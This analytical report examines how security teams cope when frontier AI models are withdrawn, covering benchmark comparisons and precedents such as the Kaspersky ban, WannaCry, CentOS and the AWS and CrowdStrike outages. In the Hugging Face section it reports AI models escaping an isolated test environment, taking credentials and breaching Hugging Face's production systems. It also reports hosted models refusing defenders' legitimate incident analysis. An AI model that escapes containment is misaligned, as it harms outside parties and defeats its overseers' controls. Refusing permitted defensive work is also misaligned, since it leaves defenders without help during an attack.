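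Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that relying on open-weight models carries more political risk than people assume. Chinese companies now make the leading ones, and some defenders may not be allowed to use them. New open-weight models may also depend on American ones. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on answers from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If the suggestion is right, a long withdrawal of the American models would also delay the open-weight models meant to replace them.

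A replacement model can also be less reliable over a long job. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* rated GLM-5.2 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 overall, but found it less reliable. In one suite of multi-step attacks, GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges, often completing the early stages and then losing track of the task. The same might happen if a team handed it a half-finished investigation.

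### From exploits to repairs

ExploitBench gives models the finished patch, so it doesn't test whether they could have written one. CAISI's software tests are closer to testing repair, and weaker models trail Mythos Preview by less on them. Opus 4.8 scored 67% as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and 97% as high on SWE-Bench Verified. GLM-5.2 scored 37% and 84% as high.

SWE-Bench Verified probably overstates how well the substitutes compare with Mythos Preview, because it is public and widely used, and top scores are already near the maximum. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, Opus 4.8 got 76% of Mythos Preview's score, GLM-5.2 got 52% and GPT-5.5 got 97%. A team that lost Mythos Preview in the summer would therefore have had a good replacement for general programming in GPT-5.5, a rival company's model, provided it was still available and did not refuse the work.

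Reproducing a flaw is also closer to repair than exploiting it is, because whoever writes the patch needs an input that triggers the flaw to check that the patch works. The CyberGym test measures reproduction on 1,507 flaws. Z.ai reports scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is practically a tie. The models may differ more on the remaining flaws, but for most known flaws the choice of model seems to matter little at this step.

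A few tests have measured patching directly. BountyBench, an earlier test that Lee and Brumley compare with theirs, separately scored how well agents exploited and patched 40 web-application flaws for which companies had paid rewards. In the 2025 results, OpenAI's programming agent Codex CLI patched 90% of the flaws but exploited only 32.5%. Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. The best exploiter, a custom agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exploited 67.5% but patched only 60%. A team that chose its fallback by exploit score would have ended up with one of the worse patchers. These models are long out of date, but a newer model that exploits flaws well may still patch them poorly.

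The US defence research agency DARPA tested complete systems in August 2025, in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered programs that had to find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers planted 70 flaws in open-source software, and the teams together found 54 and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. A patch took 45 minutes on average. So automatic repair was practical before Mythos existed, at least for flaws that a machine could confirm.

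Tests like these count a patch as a success if it stops the known attack and the program still passes its checks. Researchers call such a patch plausible, which is weaker than correct. Suppose a program copies a user's name into a space that holds 64 characters, and a 100-character name crashes it. A patch that rejects only names of exactly 100 characters would stop that crash and pass the program's checks, but a 101-character name would still get through. A correct patch would reject any name longer than 64 characters.

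*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined GenProg, an early repair system that had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs, and found correct patches for two. Most of the other patches amounted to deleting the feature that contained the bug. Current models write far better patches than GenProg did, but a patch that passes its tests may still miss another input that reaches the same flaw, leave the same mistake elsewhere in the code, or break something that no test covers.

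How much a passing test proves depends on the flaw. When a patch for a memory error fails, the program often crashes again, which is easy to detect. Mosk distinguishes memory errors from flaws such as missing permission checks, which no automatic test can confirm because someone has to know how the software is meant to behave. Even a plausible patch for that kind of flaw needs review by someone with that knowledge.

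A team on a weaker model could therefore keep closing flaws at its usual rate while more of its patches were wrong. It would need more human review just when its engineers were busiest. The fallback's safeguards can make this worse. According to OpenAI, the public version of GPT-6 Astra at launch would review code and write patches but refused to write proof-of-concept exploits. A team could have used it to write a fix, but not to test the fix by attacking it.

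### The dispute over how much the best model matters

Schneier and others think cheaper models can come close to Mythos with good software around them. This software, often called a harness, chooses which code the model reads, runs tools for it and checks its answers. Joshua Saxe, who works on AI and security, called Mythos an incremental advance, but the signatories of the June open letter thought losing the best tools set defenders back.

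The best evidence for Schneier's side comes from searches for particular kinds of flaw. The security company Semgrep tested how well AI systems find a common web flaw that lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports the scores, which combine the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that were correct. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, two set-ups of Claude Code scored 37% and 28%, and Semgrep's own purpose-built pipeline scored 53% to 61%. The pipeline led every general-purpose set-up by more than GLM-5.2 led either Claude Code set-up.

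Graphistry found something similar for investigating attacks. GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, level with some set-ups that used proprietary models, while Claude Opus in Graphistry's own harness solved 35. Both companies sell the harness that did best in their test, and neither test separates the harness's effect from the model's. Still, the results suggest that a security team's performance depends on more than the model. If a provider withdraws the model, the team can keep using its harness as long as it works with a different one.

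Harnesses helped much less with exploit writing. Lee and Brumley tried coaching the models partway through and running them in their makers' own tools. These methods could save time and money, and GPT-5.5 reached full code execution on its one flaw when run in its maker's tool. But neither method brought any public model close to the 18 flaws that Mythos Preview exploited without its maker's tools.

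Saxe's description, "incremental", also fits exploit writing badly. Epoch AI traces some of the scepticism about Mythos Preview to people who had used a version older than the one released in April. Early comparisons with GPT-5.5 also used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Newer tests with more headroom, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, convinced Epoch AI that Mythos Preview was a big jump in turning flaws into attacks. "Incremental" is more reasonable for the gains in ordinary bug fixing, where Opus 4.8 was already close behind.

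Results from real companies support the signatories on finding flaws. Mosk credited Mythos Preview with a large rise in disclosures, even after accounting for Opus 4.6. The sample included Google and Microsoft, which could build almost any harness they wanted, so better harnesses had apparently not made up for the older model. Newer fallbacks are stronger than Opus 4.6, so the loss might be smaller today.

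A team that loses the best model should therefore expect to find fewer hard flaws and to prove fewer of them exploitable. Its repairs of flaws already reported should suffer less, if it has a good harness and reviewers who can catch bad patches. That also depends heavily on whether the fallback model refuses the work.

### The Hugging Face response

The company in the senators' letter was Hugging Face, which runs the site where most people download open-weight models. OpenAI's models broke into the company in July 2026. OpenAI had been running *ExploitGym* with reduced safeguards, in what it believed was an isolated environment. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems.

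Hugging Face's security team then had to work out what the intruders had done, but the hosted models it tried refused to analyse the attack records. The team finished the investigation, which covered more than 17,000 events, using a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

The same services would presumably still have answered routine questions that day, but the team had lost access without warning for the task that mattered. Records of a real attack tend to contain exploit code, hostile commands and stolen credentials, and a safety classifier can hardly distinguish a responder from an intruder based on them. A team that uses a model only for everyday work may not trigger such a refusal until an attack is under way. Even through its fastest current vetting route, Anthropic aims to answer in two days, which is a long time to wait with an intruder in the network.

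OpenAI had loosened the safeguards on the models that carried out the attack, while the hosted models available to the defenders had theirs on. Based on later tests, OpenAI says its normal production safeguards would have prevented the intrusion.

Hugging Face was better placed than most victims would be, because it had the staff and hardware to run a very large model at short notice. It was also lucky that Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only a month earlier. Graphistry's results suggest that weaker models are better suited to sorting through logs than to writing exploits. A model on the team's own machines also sends nothing to an outside provider, which is an advantage when the records may contain working passwords.

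The case is the clearest known example of a defender having to replace a frontier model during an attack, and the replacement worked. It isn't publicly known how many hours the team lost to the refusals, or whether the intruders got any further in that time.

The same thing could happen again. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it planned to allow malware analysis and the writing of detection rules only later, through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. It also warned that its safety checks might interrupt legitimate defensive work. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the paused action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's developer platform stops, so an automated response system would need a person or a second model to take over.

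### How people cope without the tool

If no other model is good enough, engineers have to work by hand. The closest thing to an experiment on this began on 31 March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority moved against ChatGPT and OpenAI blocked the service in the country for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses hourly records from the code-hosting site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with those in other European countries, more than 8,000 people in all. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, a loss of roughly one working day each.

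Part of that recovery probably came from Italians regaining access to ChatGPT, because their use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time. Kreitmeir and Raschky's follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users. It found that after the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The 50% fall is therefore a poor guide to what any particular team would lose.

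The Italian ban is an even poorer guide for security teams in 2026. ChatGPT was four months old when the ban came, and programmers mostly asked it questions or had it write short pieces of code. Losing an agent that has been working on a repair for two days is a bigger interruption. Italians could also disguise their location to get around the ban, which would not have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic switched the models off everywhere. The Italian case is a better guide to a location-based block, which some users would get around within days.

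A short ban can't show whether people lose skills while they have the tool. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in a Lancet journal. Four Polish clinics had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths during a bowel examination. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced the system.

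Before using AI part-time for three months, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, the figure was 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of six percentage points is statistically significant. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each. If AI use caused the drop, it reduced their detection rate by about a fifth.

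That "if" is in serious doubt because the study had no clinics without AI for comparison, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The doctors also did far more examinations after the AI arrived (1,382, counting those with AI), and fatigue may have made them miss more. The result applies best to engineers who scan code for suspicious patterns, which also takes sustained attention. It applies less well to patching, where engineers have tests and debugging tools and can spend an afternoon on a decision.

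In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library and gave a randomly chosen half AI help. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the group that had been helped averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill that matters most when a patch fails for no obvious reason. The AI group did not finish the work significantly faster. The test was small, covering only an hour or so with a new library.

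Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, deliberately removed students' access to GPT-4. Nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics, some of them with GPT-4, and then took an exam without it. Those who had used an ordinary chat version did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in the exam. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. Security engineers differ from high-school students, and their employers care more about fixed software than exam results. The study is still useful to managers because good results with a model did not indicate how well people would do without it.

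Some programmers now avoid working without AI when they have the choice. METR, which evaluates AI models, pays experienced developers to do randomly chosen tasks with or without AI. METR reported in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that 30% to 50% of them had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. This shows a preference, and an engineer facing a live attack would presumably work without AI if necessary. But people who avoid unaided work get little practice at it, so they would be poorly prepared if a model were withdrawn unexpectedly.

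## Case histories of security software and platforms that lost support

The US Commerce Department's June 2026 order gave defenders no time to prepare for losing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The closest precedent is the department's 2024 ban on antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. That ban let American users keep getting updates for 101 days. In most other well-known cases, the maker stopped supporting its own product and gave much longer notice.

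### The Kaspersky ban

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced its ban on Kaspersky software on 20 June 2024. The bureau's *Final Determination* (2024) barred the company from making new agreements with American customers from 20 July. On 29 September, Kaspersky had to stop updating its programs and their signatures, the patterns antivirus software uses to recognise known malware. It also had to stop providing American users with the Kaspersky Security Network, a cloud service that analyses suspicious files from their machines.

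Russian law requires Kaspersky to help the country's security services, and antivirus software has access to everything on a computer. The department feared that Russia could use that access to copy data, install malware or withhold signature updates from chosen customers. Its objection did not depend on how well the product caught viruses. As in June 2026, officials decided that a risk to national security outweighed any benefit the product gave defenders.

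The June order took effect at once, whereas the Kaspersky ban came nearly three years after the Justice Department referred the case to Commerce in August 2021. Commerce sent Kaspersky its initial decision in October 2023, gave it about three months to reply in writing, and considered the safeguards it proposed before rejecting them.

The department could give notice in 2024 partly because the risk was old. Federal agencies had been under orders to remove Kaspersky's products since 2017, so another 101 days added little risk. The notice period still left a company that officials thought capable of sabotage in control of its software. With Fable 5, the concern was the users, any of whom could have used a notice period to do harm. The Kaspersky ban therefore doesn't show that the department could safely have given everyone notice in June. But the department might have been able to exempt some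 defenders, since it approved more than 100 organisations two weeks later.

101 days would be generous for a team repairing flaws. The usual disclosure period is 90 days, so the team would keep its model past the deadline for every flaw already reported to it.

The ban also allowed Kaspersky to keep selling threat intelligence, training and advice on responding to incidents, as long as these were purely informational. The June order made no such distinction between uses of the models.

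Customers who kept using Kaspersky's antivirus software broke no law but took on the risk themselves, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned them that "your software and services will degrade", quoted in Security Affairs' *US bans sale of Kaspersky products*. Without updates, an installed copy would still detect the malware covered by its last update, but it would miss more and more newer malware.

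Some customers used Kaspersky's technology through another company's product. Broadcom, for example, offered it as an option in a Symantec tool that scans files for malware. In *End-of-Sale End-of-Support Information for Kaspersky Antivirus*, Broadcom told existing customers that their Kaspersky updates would end by 29 September. Teams that reach Mythos 5 through another company's product depend on it in the same indirect way.

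### The forced move to UltraAV

Kaspersky chose the replacement antivirus for many of its American customers. In early September it announced a deal to move its roughly one million US customers to UltraAV, an antivirus brand owned by the American company Pango Group. On 19 September, Windows users found that an update had removed Kaspersky and installed UltraAV, according to SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky’s US Exit Sparks Outrage as UltraAV Takes Over Systems Without Consent*. Mac and mobile users had to install UltraAV themselves, according to Slashdot's *Kaspersky Defends Stealth Swap of Antivirus Software on US Computers*.

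Some users complained that they couldn't remove UltraAV, that it came back after a restart, or that it blocked legitimate programs. Nobody seems to know how many had these problems. Accounts differ on how customers were warned about the switch. Pango Group's *Statement on Kaspersky U.S. Customers Transition to UltraAV* (2024) said Kaspersky had begun telling customers on 5 September, and that all of them could see notices in the application and on their account pages. SecurityWeek found that many had missed or ignored the email, and that no notice appeared on their computers before the switch.

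Pango said it wanted to avoid any gap in protection, and the switch probably achieved that for Windows users, since it came ten days before the last permitted updates. But the switch also showed the power over users' machines that had worried the government. Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, said Kaspersky had had total control of those machines. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not mind Kaspersky removing its own software but objected to it installing another company's without consent.

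An automatic switch between AI models is less intrusive, because it installs nothing, though a security team still needs to know when it happens.

Companies were slower to leave Kaspersky. In *The Aftermath of the Kaspersky Ban*, Umbelino and Olcott of Bitsight, a company that rates other companies' security, tracked which organisations' computers were contacting Kaspersky's update servers. Of the American organisations they had seen doing this earlier in 2024, 58% had apparently stopped by 30 November, two months after the cut-off. More than 1,000 had not, and 19 American government agencies were also still contacting the servers.

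Some of that traffic may have come from researchers studying the servers. The rest shows that the software was still installed, but not whether it was receiving updates. If Kaspersky obeyed the order, about two-fifths of its earlier American business users may have been running antivirus software that was no longer updated to detect new malware, even though they had 101 days to replace it.

Umbelino and Olcott credit the American ban with a fall in Kaspersky's use worldwide, from nearly 22,000 organisations in April to about 8,000. The ban may well have contributed, but they could not separate its effect from other reasons for leaving a Russian supplier. In Germany, where the authorities had only warned against the software, use fell by 69%, more than in the United States.

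### Windows XP and WannaCry

People often cite the WannaCry attack of May 2017 as proof of what happens when organisations keep using software past its end of life, the date when security updates stop. WannaCry was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. It got in through a flaw in Windows file sharing, encrypted the victim's files and demanded a ransom. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was among the best-known victims.

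Microsoft ended normal support for Windows XP on 8 April 2014, after seven years of warning, according to the Government Technology blog's *Update on the Customer Support Agreement for Windows XP* (2015). In September 2013, about 85% of the NHS's 800,000 PCs still ran it, according to research quoted in Digital Health's *Cabinet Office agrees one year XP deal* (2014). The government then bought another year of updates for the whole public sector for £5.548 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Government signs £5.5m Microsoft deal to extend Windows XP support*. It let that agreement lapse in April 2015.

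Two years later, WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the worm had infected 34 of them and locked them out of devices. The other 46 were not infected but reported disruption, for example because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. NHS England estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled, and five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

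Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and only a minority ran XP, so the lapsed agreement does not explain most of the infections. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on 14 March, 59 days before the attack, but the affected organisations had not installed it. NHS Digital, which ran the service's national IT, had sent urgent alerts about the patch in March and April.

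Data from outside the NHS show a similar pattern. Kaspersky found that 98.4% of the WannaCry attacks its software logged were against Windows 7, according to Computerworld's *No, Windows XP didn't fuel WannaCry*. The software blocked these attacks, so the figure describes Kaspersky's customers, not the worm's victims. BitSight found that 67% of 160,000 infected computers it examined ran Windows 7 without the latest updates, according to The Washington Times (2017).

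Windows 7 was also much more common than XP, running on about 53% of Windows PCs compared with 8% for XP, but that can't explain the whole difference. If the worm had infected both systems at equal rates, XP would have made up about 13% of the infections across the two. Costin Raiu of Kaspersky said his team had seen fewer than a dozen XP infections, most of them probably from researchers infecting their own machines.

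Laboratory tests explain why. *WannaCry* (2017), by Kryptos Logic, the security company whose researcher stopped the outbreak, describes exposing a network of unpatched machines to an infected server. The worm infected the Windows 7 machine after several attempts. It infected neither of the two XP machines, though one crashed occasionally. XP had the flaw, but WannaCry's exploit didn't work reliably on it. Crashes still cause problems in a hospital, so infection counts may somewhat understate the trouble on XP.

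A hospital that followed official advice and moved from XP to Windows 7, but didn't install the March patch, was more exposed to this worm than one that had stayed on XP. That was an accident of the attackers' code, and a better version might have worked on both. Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) announced a free patch for XP on the day of the attack, a step which Microsoft called "highly unusual". The company could move so fast in May apparently because it was already making XP patches for customers who paid for custom support. In June, Microsoft (2017) issued more patches for old versions because it feared attacks by governments.

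WannaCry is therefore better evidence about installing patches than about the end of support. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected cyber-security at 88 trusts and failed them all, but it had no power to make them improve. Installing patches is also the step that losing a frontier model would affect least.

The National Audit Office reported that managing their internet-facing firewalls would also have guarded organisations against infection in the attack, whether or not they had patched. A team that loses its model partway through a repair can sometimes protect users in a similar way until the patch is ready.

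### CentOS Linux 8

CentOS Linux was a free copy of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, a commercial operating system for servers. Many companies ran the paid version on their most important machines and CentOS on the rest. On 8 December 2020, Bowen (2020) announced in *CentOS Project shifts focus to CentOS Stream* that support for version 8 would end at the close of 2021. The previous end date was May 2029, according to Wikinews' *Red Hat to move focus away from CentOS in favour of Stream*. Users lost more than seven years of expected updates but had almost 13 months to find a replacement.

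Most of the anger in the hundreds of comments on the announcement was about a broken expectation. Users had chosen CentOS because it matched Red Hat's product exactly, and the project now recommended CentOS Stream, a development version that runs slightly ahead of Red Hat's. One administrator, who had ten CentOS machines for every Red Hat one, had just begun moving the CentOS machines to version 8. For people in that position, the length of the notice mattered less than having to repeat a migration they had barely started.

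Others soon released free replacements, including AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux. Figures posted to the CentOS mailing list (2021) show how many machines had moved by 1 November, two months before support ended. They count systems that fetch add-on software from a widely used repository.

| System | Machines counted on 1 November 2021 |
|---|---|
| CentOS Linux | 461,424 |
| CentOS Stream | 56,902 |
| Rocky Linux | 28,167 |
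| AlmaLinux | 25,880 |

Ten months of notice had not been enough for administrators to move most CentOS Linux machines. There were still about four of them for every machine on the three alternatives combined. Some administrators had presumably moved to systems the table leaves out, and many may have planned to switch in December.

The CentOS Project did not move users automatically, which avoided the complaints that Kaspersky would later face but left users who did nothing on unsupported software. Its *CentOS Linux EOL* promised to keep the software on the project's download servers until 31 January 2022, unless someone found a flaw scoring 9 or more on the ten-point severity scale. In that case the project would remove the software sooner, because it could no longer supply a fix.

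Switching became harder after the deadline. The CentOS Project's *January 2022 Newsletter* (2022) gave two commands for converting a machine to CentOS Stream. By 1 February the commands no longer worked, because the project had moved the old packages to an archive. Administrators who had waited needed new instructions.

By then, researchers had disclosed PwnKit (January 2022), a serious flaw that let any ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it. TuxCare (2022), which sells extended support for old Linux systems, noted that the flaw affected most distributions and had been in the code for twelve years. CentOS 8 had the same flaws after support ended as before, but the project no longer owed users a fix when someone published one.

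CentOS has proved hard to leave. In a 2025 survey by the software vendor Perforce, more than a quarter of 433 respondents said their organisations still used it, although every version had passed its end of life, according to FOSS Force. The survey is small, and those organisations could be running CentOS on one server or a thousand. Some may also have been paying another company for patches.

### Windows 10

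Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, a date it had set when it released the system ten years earlier. Windows 10 still accounted for roughly two-fifths of Windows desktop use that month, according to StatCounter's estimate from web traffic.

Microsoft sold an extension, as it had for XP, but this time to home users too. Businesses could buy up to three years of security updates, starting at $61 per device for the first year. The price doubled each year, so all three years cost $427 per device. Home users could get a first extra year for $30, or free if they backed up their settings to a Microsoft account.

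StatCounter doesn't separate computers that get the extra updates from those that don't, so its figure is an upper limit on unprotected use. The doubling price gives companies a reason to leave Windows 10 that the British government's flat payment for XP lacked. But an expensive machine that can't run Windows 11, such as a hospital scanner, may still be cheaper to keep than to replace.

### Western vendors' exit from Russia

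After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, several Western suppliers left the Russian market within weeks. Cisco announced in early March that it was stopping business there and in Belarus. Fortinet, which makes firewalls, stopped sales and support, while the Slovak antivirus company ESET stopped new sales. These withdrawals resembled June 2026 more than the planned retirements did, because they were political and came with little warning, and Russian customers couldn't buy an extension.

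What customers lost depended on how the product worked. A firewall in a company's own server room keeps filtering traffic after its maker ends support, though it gradually falls behind on new threats. A service that runs in the maker's cloud can stop the same day.

In May 2022 President Putin signed a decree barring state bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from using security products from "unfriendly" countries, starting in January 2025. The government evidently expected replacement to be slow, since it allowed more than two and a half years even though some of the suppliers had already left.

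The vendors' exit from Russia is good evidence that a whole country's defenders can lose their suppliers in a few weeks, but its effect on security is much harder to establish. Attacks on Russian organisations multiplied after the invasion, so a rise in breaches would not show that lost support had caused it. Many published counts come from Russian security companies, which sell the replacements and mostly see what happens to their own customers.

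### How losing a hosted model differs

| Case | Notice to users | Did the old product keep running? | Did updates continue? | Who paid for the move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky in the US, 2024 | 101 days | Yes, unless an update replaced it with UltraAV | No | Users, though UltraAV kept the same price |
| Windows XP, 2014 | About seven years | Yes | For customers who paid, with free patches in 2017 | Users |
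| CentOS Linux 8, 2021 | Almost 13 months | Yes | No | Users |
| Windows 10, 2025 | Ten years | Yes | For users who paid or met conditions | Users |
| Western vendors in Russia, 2022 | Days or weeks | Usually, if it ran on the customer's machines | Often not | Users |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | None | No | Not applicable | Users, though Anthropic kept older models available |

In most of these cases the old product worked as well the day after the cut-off as the day before, and the danger came later. As an invented example, suppose researchers publish two serious flaws a month in an operating system that has just lost support. It has no extra unfixed flaws on the first day, two after a month and 24 after a year. People put off leaving because nothing seems to go wrong for some time.

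When a team loses access to a hosted model, by contrast, all of the model's help stops at once, in the middle of the team's work, but the loss adds no new flaw to the team's own systems. The risk grows only because repairs are slower, and if the model comes back, the team can work through the backlog. An unsupported operating system doesn't recover this way unless its maker resumes patching it, as Microsoft briefly did for XP, so its users have to replace it.

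The difference also affects what notice can achieve. Many users stayed on Kaspersky, XP and CentOS well into or beyond the notice period, which they could do because the software still ran. Nobody can stay on a hosted model after the provider switches it off, so notice of a shutdown date would probably move more people to act. Those who ignored it would be left with stalled work, but there would be no outdated copies for attackers to exploit years later.

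When software keeps running after support ends, its users have time to finish what they are doing. A Kaspersky customer who was cleaning up an infection on 29 September could keep using the installed program the next day. The British government paid £5.5 million for similar extra time on a much larger scale. Users of a hosted model get this time only if the provider offers it, and a government order can forbid the provider from doing so.

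Some products combine both kinds of loss. Kaspersky's customers lost the cloud service on the last day of support, while the program on their machines gradually went out of date. That program also became a security risk, because antivirus software with deep access to a computer is dangerous if nobody fixes its flaws.

An open-weight model on a team's own hardware is closer to Windows XP than to Fable 5, because the copy still runs if its maker stops releasing new versions or leaves the country. It will lack information about flaws published after its training unless someone supplies the details, and the software that runs it will need a source of security updates. A team that keeps such a copy as a fallback therefore has to maintain it even when it isn't in use.

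## Investigations of cloud, security-software and vulnerability-database failures

If a shared service fails, products that seem unrelated can fail together, including ones a team was keeping as backups, whereas the loss of support for one product usually harms only its own users. Engineers often publish detailed accounts of shared-service failures, called post-mortems, so outsiders can learn far more about them than about what happened to defenders in June 2026.

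### The AWS failure of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power from groups of data centres called regions. Late on 19 October 2025, its Northern Virginia region began to fail, and most services there took fourteen and a half hours to recover. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the event to one blank entry in DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses.

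The entry belonged to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use to keep track of their own work. A program called the planner regularly draws up a list of working addresses for DynamoDB, and three copies of a second program, the enactor, independently publish the latest list. That night one enactor was running unusually late. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but a newer list had gone live by the time it published, and it overwrote that list with its old one. A second enactor had just finished its own work and was deleting old lists, including the one that was now live. This left DynamoDB with no address and the system in a state that no enactor could repair. AWS ran three enactors so that the system could survive the loss of one, but it failed because two working enactors interfered with each other.

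New connections to DynamoDB began failing at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and had restored the address by 2:25 a.m., but most of the disruption happened after that.

AWS also rents out virtual servers through a service called EC2. The system that launches them holds a lease on each physical machine and needs DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. Servers already running carried on normally, but as leases expired, AWS had fewer machines on which to start new ones. When DynamoDB returned, the launch system tried to renew all the expired leases at once. There were so many that renewals timed out before they finished and went back into the queue, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse". The engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting new work and restarting parts of the system, which cleared the queues by 5:28.

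New servers then started without working network connections because the system that sends out network settings had its own backlog. As a result, the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers and stop using any that seem unhealthy, kept dropping good servers and taking them back. Automatic failover removed working capacity until engineers turned it off at 9:36 a.m. Most services were back to normal by 2:20 p.m. AWS restored the last damaged clusters of Redshift, its data-analysis service, at 4:05 the next morning, more than 25 hours after engineers had corrected the original fault.

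*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) draws on 156 serious incidents in systems that run AI models to recommend more automatic failover. But failover can make things worse when the health checks it relies on are wrong, as happened with the load balancers.

### Backups that depended on the same region

Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those copies throughout the outage, although changes were copied slowly to and from Virginia. Some other fallbacks failed because they relied on Virginia in ways their users could hardly have known about.

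Some customers had trouble signing in to AWS's management console in other regions. Redshift customers in every region could not run queries with one common type of login for about an hour and a half, because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in Virginia wherever the customer was. AWS's support centre moved to another region as designed, but a system that supplies it with customer account information then returned invalid data, which locked legitimate customers out. AWS had prepared for that system to stop responding, but not for it to return invalid data. For almost three hours, customers could not open a support case about the outage.

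The messaging service Signal was also down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). A security team using Signal as its emergency channel would have lost it just as its other systems were failing.

InfoQ (2025) reported that the post-mortem set off a debate among engineers about whether to spread systems across regions or leave public clouds. Copies in other regions clearly helped DynamoDB users. But no customer could have found the Redshift defect by studying its own system's design, so teams can discover some dependencies only by testing their fallbacks. Even a test might miss a dependency that appears only when a whole region fails.

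A hosted AI model can also have the same weakness in several regions. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 worked poorly in seven regions of Microsoft's Azure cloud for about 20 hours, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). A customer with accounts in several of those regions still depended on the same model. Running Fable 5 on several companies' clouds did not help in June either, because the order applied to the model wherever it ran.

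### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside Windows so that it can watch for attacks. The company sends out frequent small updates describing new attack techniques. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed computers running Falcon.

The update caused Falcon to look for 21 pieces of data when the program had supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing one from memory it wasn't allowed to access, and because it runs in the core of Windows, the whole machine crashed. Many machines loaded the same file when they restarted and crashed again. CrowdStrike had released the update based on tests from March, and it was live for only 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows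 devices. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported that these were under 1% of all Windows devices but included machines at hospitals and airlines.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it. Most of those stuck in the loop could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to find its recovery key. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so any remaining damage could not be distinguished from normal variation.

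CrowdStrike added a check on 25 July that stops the program from reading beyond the data it has. It also hired two outside companies to review Falcon's code and its release process, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). The company promised to release such updates in stages and give customers more control over when they receive them. However, a customer that waits a day to see whether an update is safe also waits a day for its protection against a new attack.

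CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed its customers' computers, which losing access to a hosted model does not do. A new safety classifier is a closer parallel to that update because it can reach every customer at once and block legitimate security work the same day. But the provider can undo a bad classifier on its own machines, whereas CrowdStrike needed its customers' staff to repair the crashed computers.

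### The CVE programme's day of warning

An expiring contract, rather than a technical fault, nearly interrupted the CVE vulnerability catalogue in 2025. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the catalogue under a contract with CISA, warned the programme's board on 15 April that the contract would expire the next day. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025), existing records would have stayed online, but MITRE would have added no new ones after 16 April.

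The catalogue would therefore have declined gradually, as unsupported software does. Matt Tait, an executive at the security firm Corellium, told KrebsOnSecurity that companies would have to watch many other places for news of flaws and more often install updates in the wrong order. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, expected defenders to waste time working out whether they were discussing the same flaw.

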